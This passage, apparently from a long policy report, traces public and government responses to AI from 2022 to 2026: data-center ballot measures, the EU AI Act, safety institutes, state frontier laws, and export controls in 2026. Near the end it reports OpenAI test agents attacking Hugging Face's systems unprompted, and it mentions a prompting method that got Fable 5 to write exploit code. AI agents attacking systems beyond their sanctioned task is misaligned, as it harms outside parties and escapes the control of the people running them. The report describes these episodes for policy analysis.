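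Few of the measures were outright bans. The most common was a cap on a site's electricity demand, typically 25 megawatts, which allows ordinary data centers but blocks the largest. Some limited size or the conversion of farmland, some required voters' consent, and some paused construction for a set period, such as 180 days. One Kansas measure banned for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Ohio, which had about half the measures, the cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centers, with 76 and 77 percent in favor. But the towns that voted were not typical. Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so many of these places already had organized opponents.

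None of these rules concerns what an AI system can do. The reasons people give are mostly local as well. Survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults in August 2026 to explain their views of data centers in their own words, and Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) gives the results:

| Reason for opposing a data center | Share of respondents |
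|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Local and environmental complaints outnumbered complaints about AI by about four to one. Electricity had also become an election issue by November 2025, when Georgia's voters removed two Republicans from the commission that regulates utilities after the main power company had raised bills six times in two years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). When Cygnal (2026), a polling firm, asked voters in February 2026 what they associated with data centers, only 22 percent thought of enabling AI, and 20 percent thought of storing data.

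The broader reading has some support, because attitudes toward AI and data centers go together. In the exit poll, people who thought AI does more harm than good opposed a local data center, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one. People may also cite noise or water when they dislike the whole industry. Nazzaro and Frazin observe that data centers are one of the few tangible forms AI takes, and they quote a campaigner who thinks the opposition reflects a fear of losing jobs to AI. But party loyalty could produce the same pattern, since Democrats are both more worried about AI and more hostile to data centers. On the available evidence, I think advanced AI is a much weaker motive than bills, water and land.

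Voters in these towns could see AI's data centers, and they adopted rules suited to buildings. A 25-megawatt cap doesn't help a town learn what a model trained elsewhere can do, or protect its bank or school from that model. The votes may still matter indirectly, because they showed politicians that opposing part of the AI industry can be popular. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make his state the center of AI development, but he announced a halt to new data-center permits before losing his seat.

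### What visible systems have changed

Pew's figures on concern fit the claim that societies respond to AI they can see. Concern hardly moved in the year before ChatGPT and rose sharply within months of its release. But the readiness model assumes that each visible year adds a similar amount of readiness, whereas general concern rose once and then levelled off. If other parts of readiness follow the same pattern, *b* starts high and soon falls, and a fourth visible year adds much less than the first.

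Concern about AI has been more widespread than some other parts of public readiness. Even in 2021, twice as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited. By October 2026, about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, including majorities of both parties. Chatbot use has spread to half the population, but there is little sign that people judge AI's abilities more accurately, and voters still rank AI below most other issues. The public also has not gained confidence in the institutions that would have to act. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) found that 63 percent doubted in January 2026 that the federal government could regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023.

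## Laws and institutions after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2025

Americans' concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. Governments responded more slowly and at very different speeds. Over three years they passed laws, opened offices to test AI models and held international summits. In 2025 some governments began to undo this work.

### How long governments took

The table counts days from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The European dates come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and *Article 113* of the EU's AI Act, which sets when each part of the Act applies.

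| Step | Date | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority restricts ChatGPT | 30 March 2023 | 120 |
| China publishes draft rules on generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 132 |
| China publishes the final rules | 13 July 2023 | 225 |
| China's rules take effect | 15 August 2023 | 258 |
| President Biden signs an executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 334 |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | 9 December 2023 | 374 |
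| The AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 610 |
| Its duties for general-purpose AI models begin | 2 August 2025 | 976 |
| Fines for breaking those duties become possible | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 |

The EU took a little over one year after ChatGPT's release to reach a political deal on AI rules, and nearly four years to reach the point where it could first issue fines.

Italy's figure is misleading in a different way, because most of the 120 days passed before its authority began its inquiry into ChatGPT. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), its final decision on the case, the inquiry began with press reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. The order followed ten days later. According to Il Foglio (2023), the authority's president had issued it alone under an emergency procedure, and it would lapse unless the full board confirmed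 it within a month. OpenAI took the service offline in Italy and, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, offered to cooperate. In April the authority gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet its conditions, and the service returned on 28 April. The authority did not close the case until November 2024, when it imposed a €15 million fine that OpenAI said it would appeal.

The Cyberspace Administration of China issued rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT appeared. Within months it was drafting new ones, apparently because chatbots had become so popular, according to Hogan Lovells' *China's proposals to regulate generative AI*. Under the new rules, companies would have to submit a security assessment before launching a product, Ye (2023) reported in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*.

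The draft (translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023) also required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no chatbot could meet. Seven government bodies jointly issued the final rules, which asked companies only to take effective steps to improve accuracy and exempted systems not offered to the public in China. The regulator took 132 days to write the draft and another three months to revise it into workable rules.

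Biden's order was the broadest American response. It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks and used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers report very large training runs and their safety test results to the government. Congress passed no comparable statute, so a later president could cancel the order without Congress.

### Counting the response

One analyst's hand-compiled list of AI regulatory events from 2015 to 2025 gives a better picture of the overall pace than a few famous measures do. The list averages 0.15 events a month before ChatGPT's release and 1.00 a month afterwards, which implies roughly 14 events in almost eight years and 37 in the next three. With so few events, the averages could change considerably if someone else chose what to include.

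Some of the increase would probably have come without ChatGPT. If regulatory events had grown at the same 32 percent a year as mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, with no jump in November 2022, the later monthly average would still have been almost four times the earlier one. The actual increase in the list is nearly seven times, which leaves a factor of about 1.7 to attribute to ChatGPT. That factor is probably too low, since the 32 percent includes two years of growth after ChatGPT.

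The analyst also tested whether public attention leads to regulation. Once they accounted for how often people searched for AI online, the volume of news coverage did not help predict regulatory events. But the tests could not show whether attention comes first or whether attention, news and laws rise together.

The same analysis uses different end points for its estimates of delay. China's 258 days run to the day its rules took effect, while the EU's 373 days run only to the political agreement. The EU's rules on general-purpose models took 976 days to take effect. The analyst also counts the Chinese rules as a response to GPT-4, with a lag of only five months. But the regulator published its draft four weeks after GPT-4 came out, so it had very likely started work before the release.

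Counts of laws are larger but no easier to interpret. American states passed fewer than 10 AI-related laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025, according to *AI policy*, a summary of Stanford HAI's figures by the law firm Burges Salmon. The 2025 total was only about 15 percent higher than the 2024 total. Stanford HAI found that federal agencies issued 59 AI-related regulations in 2024, up from 25 in 2023.

Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) counts each national law in the G20 countries once, however many provisions on AI it contains. By this count, the United States passed the most laws between 2016 and 2025, with 25, followed by South Korea with 17. Yet at the end of 2025 the United States had no general federal law on advanced AI, while one of South Korea's 17 laws was a national framework act.

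### How ChatGPT changed the EU AI Act

The drafts of the EU AI Act show more closely what ChatGPT changed, because lawmakers had written several versions of the relevant provisions before it appeared. The Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text. A different country chairs the Council every six months and drafts the Council's compromises.

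The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants would count as high-risk and face strict requirements, while a spam filter would face almost none. A system that could do both, and many other tasks, did not clearly fit any category.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
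| November 2021 | Slovenia's draft for the Council | Outside the law unless someone uses it in a high-risk system |
| May 2022 | France's draft for the Council | Inside the law if it may serve a high-risk use |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk requirements, with details to follow |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties for developers of the underlying models |
| November 2023 | Spain's compromise | Duties for all such models, and more above 10²⁶ operations |
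| December 2023 | Final agreement | The same two levels, with the line at 10²⁵ |

The Slovenian draft gave general-purpose AI its own article, mainly to exclude it from the law. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) shows the reasoning, which was that systems for tasks such as translation or answering questions had no "intended purpose" in the law's sense. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still welcomed the article because it was the first time an important government had considered rules for general AI.

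France reversed the approach six months before ChatGPT. It deleted the Slovenian article and placed some duties on developers whose systems might serve high-risk uses, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records. In the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2022), France explained that it wanted to divide responsibility fairly between these developers and the companies that build products on their systems. Software companies and business associations organized against the change, and groups from several countries signed BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*.

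Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that the Council had settled its text of the AI Act on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT's release. On the day of the release, BusinessEurope (2022), a federation of employers' groups, published a statement objecting that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the law's risk-based approach. Ministers formally adopted the Council's position a week later. According to that day's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), they agreed that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to specify how after a consultation and an impact assessment.

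European governments had therefore noticed general-purpose AI before the public did. GPT-3 had been available to software developers since 2020, and image generators had drawn wide attention during 2022. But the Council was mainly concerned with such systems being built into high-risk products. Its text required no safety tests for the most capable models and created no central body to supervise them.

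The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, so it could still respond to ChatGPT. Creative Commons' *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023) describes how its political focus moved to foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Two committees approved rules for these models in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, and Parliament's *AI Act* announcement mentioned GPT. The full Parliament followed in June by 499 votes to 28, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023). Its text required developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models and register them before release. It also required developers of models that generate text or images to publish summaries of the copyrighted material used in training.

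*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) calls the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. Governments that hoped to build up their own AI companies resisted it. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules, but Agence Europe reported after the first 22 hours of the final talks that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

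The negotiators still had to decide which models deserved the stricter duties. The Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) sets out two signs of a model with "systemic risk", which Spain suggested in late November 2023. The law would presume that a model had high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). It would presume that a model had a significant effect on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU could use it. Biden had used the same 10²⁶ figure in his executive order four weeks earlier.

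The final text lowered the threshold by a factor of ten, to the 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's *Article 51, EU AI Act* (2024). Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so it falls under the stricter rules, while no model then public would clearly have crossed the higher threshold. The original ChatGPT had prompted these rules, but its model would probably have fallen below even the lower threshold, since the same estimates put its training at a few times 10²⁴ operations.

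The number of training operations is a crude measure of danger, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold and place models below it in the stricter group. Developers of models in this group must test them, including by trying to provoke failures, and reduce serious risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Spain's compromise would have required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but the final version requires this only for models in the stricter group.

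ChatGPT clearly changed what the law contained, but without the 2021 proposal the EU would have had to start from nothing in December 2022. Negotiators reached an agreement 962 days after the Commission's proposal, and ChatGPT appeared on day 588. At the same pace, a law started after ChatGPT would have been agreed in July 2025 instead of December 2023. Alarmed legislators might have worked faster, so the earlier start probably saved at most 588 days. The gain also depended on luck, because if the Parliament had finished when the Council did, the EU might have passed a law designed for single-purpose software just as chatbots became common.

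Gstrein and colleagues see the result as a shift from reactive to proactive regulation. Lawmakers were reacting to a product, but their rules also cover models nobody had yet built. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. In about eighteen months, the threshold had gone from covering a couple of models to covering models from most leading developers.

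### New offices to examine AI models

Governments need staff to apply such rules, and few had employed people who could test a leading AI model. Britain started first, promising £100 million in April 2023 for a taskforce on foundation models, led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year.

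The United States announced its own institute the same week and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It began with about $10 million, a small fraction of Britain's starting sum, although most of the companies it was meant to examine were American. Neither institute had legal power to demand access to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and later that year the two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies before release.

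These institutes gave governments a way to learn what a model can do before its developer sells it, which they had lacked in 2022. A company could still refuse to take part, and an institute that found a serious danger could only advise against release.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers and came directly out of the negotiations after ChatGPT. In November 2023 Spain argued that rules for general-purpose models would need a central enforcer, and the final agreement created one inside the Commission (Council of the EU, *Artificial intelligence act*, 2023). The Commission planned for more than 140 staff but moved many of them from existing departments. The office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine companies that break the rules on general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15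 million, whichever is higher.

The office's first large task shows how slowly such capacity develops. The Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025 to explain how developers could meet their duties. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

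### What governments undid in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, after it had been in force for 448 days. The revocation also ended the duty to report large training runs, and the Commerce Department never completed the regulation that would have made such reports routine. Much of the order's administrative work was already finished and was harder to undo. In April 2025, when the Trump administration replaced Biden's rules on how federal agencies use AI, it kept each agency's chief AI officer and public list of AI uses.

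The American institute lost its director in February. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The department also told it to study foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. The center kept its agreements with the companies and continued its technical work. In September it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

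Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and dropped questions of bias and free speech from its work. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, and its staff and budget did not shrink. The Labour government had promised in 2024 to put binding rules on the companies that develop the most powerful models, but it introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the joint declaration at the February 2025 summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley summit.

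In Europe, the retreat began in February, when the Commission announced that it would withdraw a draft law on liability for harm caused by AI. In July, dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act, but a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In November, the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The EU adopted a version of this plan, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which moves the main deadlines back by 12 to 16 months.

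The Commission designed the Act's high-risk rules in 2021, before anyone had used ChatGPT. Lawmakers wrote the duties for general-purpose models after its release, and those duties started on schedule in August 2025. This contrast could support the view that societies prepare only for AI they can see. But it may have more to do with the companies affected, since the general-purpose rules apply to a handful of developers and the high-risk rules apply to thousands of ordinary businesses.

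The reversals came after an election brought a new government to power in the United States and as European governments worried about falling behind American and Chinese companies. Fading attention does not explain them well, because Americans were as concerned about AI in June 2025 as they had been in 2023, and Downs expected institutions to survive even after the public lost interest in a problem. Preparation that depends on one government's preferences can disappear much faster than a whole society's knowledge or habits.

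### Laws on frontier models in the American states

As federal rules weakened, some states went further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law focused on the largest models might give the public a false sense of security, and asked a group of academics for advice. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which also focused on the largest models but relied mainly on disclosure.

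SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

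This law does not let California stop a release, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while an EU fine could reach 3 percent.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. Colorado had passed a broad law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending, but in August 2025 legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026.

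In 2025 the House of Representatives and President Trump both tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could not repeal those laws, but it gave companies and legislators a reason to doubt that the laws would last.

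### How much survived

As a starting point for a rough estimate, the table scores eight major responses that began in 2023 or 2024. A measure scores 1 if it was still working at about its original strength or more at the end of 2025, 0.5 if governments had weakened, redirected or delayed it, and 0 if it no longer existed.

| Response | State at the end of 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI | In force, with labelling rules added | 1 |
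| Britain's AI institute | Narrower remit, more staff | 1 |
| America's AI institute | Redirected | 0.5 |
| Biden's executive order | Revoked | 0 |
| International safety summits | Continuing with a broader agenda and less agreement | 0.5 |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | In force, fines due from August 2026 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | Operating | 1 |
| Colorado's AI Act | Delayed | 0.5 |

The eight measures total 5.5 points out of 8, a survival rate of 69 percent. Giving Biden's order half a point because agencies kept their AI officers would raise this to 75 percent. The measures were about two years old on average at the end of 2025, so 69 percent survival means a loss of about 17 percent a year, compared with the invented decay rate of 0.1 a year in the readiness model. Without the two federal American measures, the survival rate is 83 percent and the yearly loss is about 9 percent,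 close to the invented rate. The choice of measures and their equal weights are matters of judgment, and two years is a short time over which to measure decay.

The estimate also leaves out whatever governments added in 2025. Japan, South Korea and Italy each adopted a national AI law, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, and California and New York adopted state AI laws. Total legal readiness may well have risen during the year, even though the US federal government cut back.

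Equal weights probably understate what the United States lost. Most of the companies building the most capable models are American, and for 448 days Biden's order required those running very large training projects to report to the federal government. California's law restored part of that duty for many of the same companies in January 2026, but they report to a state emergency office with far less AI expertise than the federal institute.

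## Government responses in 2026 to Mythos and to the agent break-ins

At the start of 2026, no federal rule required American developers to tell the government about their most capable models. Two episodes that year show how officials react to AI abilities the public can't try. In April, Anthropic announced a model with exceptional hacking skills and gave it only to selected organizations. In July, while OpenAI was testing AI agents that used an unreleased model, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models.

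In both cases, outsiders depended on what the developers, their partners and one victim chose to tell them.

### A model for selected partners

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave eleven large partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software access to the model so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

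Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations. These are the company's own figures, and finding a flaw is easier than getting every user to install the fix. Still, this was real adaptation that happened while almost nobody outside the program could use the model.

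On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the warning on television.

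Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that major firms with early access also warned officials that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, and that officials then showed interest in tighter control. Limited visibility was therefore enough to mobilize part of the government without pressure from voters. The officials who responded were those whose own sector was in danger, and they thought mainly about cyberattacks.

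### The executive order of 2 June

The White House planned to sign an order on advanced AI in late May and had invited leading AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

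The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
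4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order expressly rules out requiring a license to release a model. It required federal agencies to design the process within 60 days, but companies can choose not to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the system could have gaps if major developers decline. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets. For example, the order tells the Treasury to lead a new clearinghouse for software flaws, but the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it.

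Trump signed his order 56 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, while Biden signed his 334 days after ChatGPT's release. Trump's order came faster partly because it requires less of companies than Biden's, which required reports on very large training runs. The government had also done some of the work already. The American AI institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Congressional Research Service finds some of the new tasks similar to those in Biden's revoked order.

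### Export controls in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

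Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the models covered and says customers kept access to all other Anthropic models. The order therefore did not name Mythos Preview, the model that had alarmed officials in April, though accounts of the episode often blur which models it covered. The order concerned access by foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both new models for everyone worldwide.

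Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal powers cited in Lutnick's letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that he feared this could happen, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

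The law firm doubts that these powers extend that far. Earlier controls covered a model's weights, but this one seemed to cover the model itself and even remote use of it. The department published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the technology is not transferred. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The military intelligence regulation also concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

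The facts are also in dispute. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models already available found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes the method as unlocking the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, whereas Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger.

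On 26 June Lutnick exempted selected partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, and on 30 June, eighteen days after the original letter, the department lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. It had also promised the government earlier access to important models and prompt notice of serious weaknesses in their safeguards. The department said it "reserves the right to reevaluate" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

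*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that, in the same weeks, officials asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first. OpenAI agreed and called the arrangement a short-term step. Officials did not need to impose a license requirement, though OpenAI had just seen the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

The government had people who could judge the risk, but no procedure connected their testing to a decision. Anthropic says that it worked with the US government for weeks before the launch, looking for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, and that CAISI's researchers later judged those safeguards extraordinarily strong. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Asked whether his bureau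 had made its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. S&P Global (2026) reports that members of both parties criticized the bureau for acting case by case. Kessler also said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said that agencies had finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. After officials reviewed the framework with companies on 4 August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the public and much of the industry did not know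 which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that a detailed public test of hacking ability could help attackers improve their own systems. But a list of duties and deadlines would not help attackers, and without one, smaller developers can't prepare and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies alike. The framework may have added to state capacity, but it added little to legal readiness because courts can't enforce it.

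| Step | Days after 7 April | Whom it bound | Capacity to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials warn bank chiefs | 0 | Nobody | Large banks had their own security teams |
| Executive order | 56 | Federal agencies | Existing testers, no new money |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 | Anthropic | Contested legal power, no interagency review |
| Controls lifted | 84 | – | CAISI had tested the new safeguards |
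| Deadline for the voluntary framework | 116 | Nobody | Unclear, because the text is secret |

While access to the model was restricted, governments responded with warnings and a voluntary process. Of these steps, only the ban bound a developer, and it came three days after a version of the model was released to the general public.

### Crackdown or acceptance

In an analysis published on 22 July, Leicht and Phillips-Robins, both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that a government without staff, tests and agreed standards has poor choices when a dangerous ability suddenly appears. It may crack down on everything, as happened in June, or it may find that it is too late to act. Their examples of the second case are model weights that have been published and chips that have already been shipped abroad.

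They call another problem "governance by streetlight". Officials regulate whatever comes to their attention, so anything a developer hides stays unregulated. Suppose a company finds that its next model can help design biological weapons, and no law requires it to report this. Its executives will remember what happened in June and may hesitate to tell the government, which would then lose time to prepare.

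They also think Mythos was a comparatively easy case. Software companies could repair flaws within weeks of receiving the model, but defenses against a biological threat would take much longer to prepare. They recommend expanding CAISI now, starting with voluntary reviews, and preparing tests for models with public weights, whose safeguards an attacker can remove. They think Congress must eventually act, but that officials shouldn't wait for it.

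The June episode fits the first half of this argument well. The second half is still a forecast, since neither Mythos nor Fable forced the government to accept a danger it had acted too late to prevent. It's also unclear how much of the June crackdown came from a lack of capacity, since CAISI had tested the models. Leicht and Phillips-Robins themselves mention reports of personal clashes between Anthropic and the administration, and suggest that passing review may depend as much on good relations with officials as on safety. If so, more testers would not have prevented the ban, though a published procedure that officials had to follow might have.

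Leicht's early August essay *Locked Down* describes a ratchet in which officials overreach, objections force them to retreat partway, and some of the overreach usually remains. The rest of the year partly supports him. The export controls ended, but the government still claimed the power to impose them, and the NSA kept its role in deciding which models the government should see first. Leicht fears that expertise and authority will drift toward the intelligence agencies, where outsiders can't challenge them, and he wants Congress to pass even a modest law soon. He thinks waiting for a crisis is risky because laws passed in a scramble tend to give the executive more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law Congress passed within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

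### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during an internal OpenAI evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. Nobody had instructed them to attack the company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and told the public the next day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in the evaluation had taken part in the attack.

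Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bills on the most capable models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would direct the Department of Homeland Security to write rules within 90 days requiring companies to keep the ability to slow or stop their systems. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days to the department, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

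The other was the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent reviewers (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce could license the reviewers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's development work in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

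Most of the FRONTIER Act was drafted before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, although its timing makes it look like a reaction. Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft on 4 June, 47 days before the disclosure, and then divided it into separate bills for different committees. The Kill Switch Act probably also existed in some form before July, since two days is very little time to write a bill and find a co-sponsor from the other party. This fits Kingdon's account, in which advocates prepare proposals in advance and push them when a brief opportunity opens.

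It may also explain why the Kill Switch Act fits the incident poorly. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and it counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The agents at OpenAI were in a structured test and used an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that made it famous. It also covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Read literally, this would exclude a new model during its first year on sale.

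Homeland Security would also have to acquire the expertise. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say CAISI, in the Commerce Department, has the deepest AI knowledge in the government and that most other agencies sorely lack it. The bill asks Homeland Security to consult Commerce before it orders a shutdown, but someone at Homeland Security would still need to know within hours whether a company's explanation was plausible.

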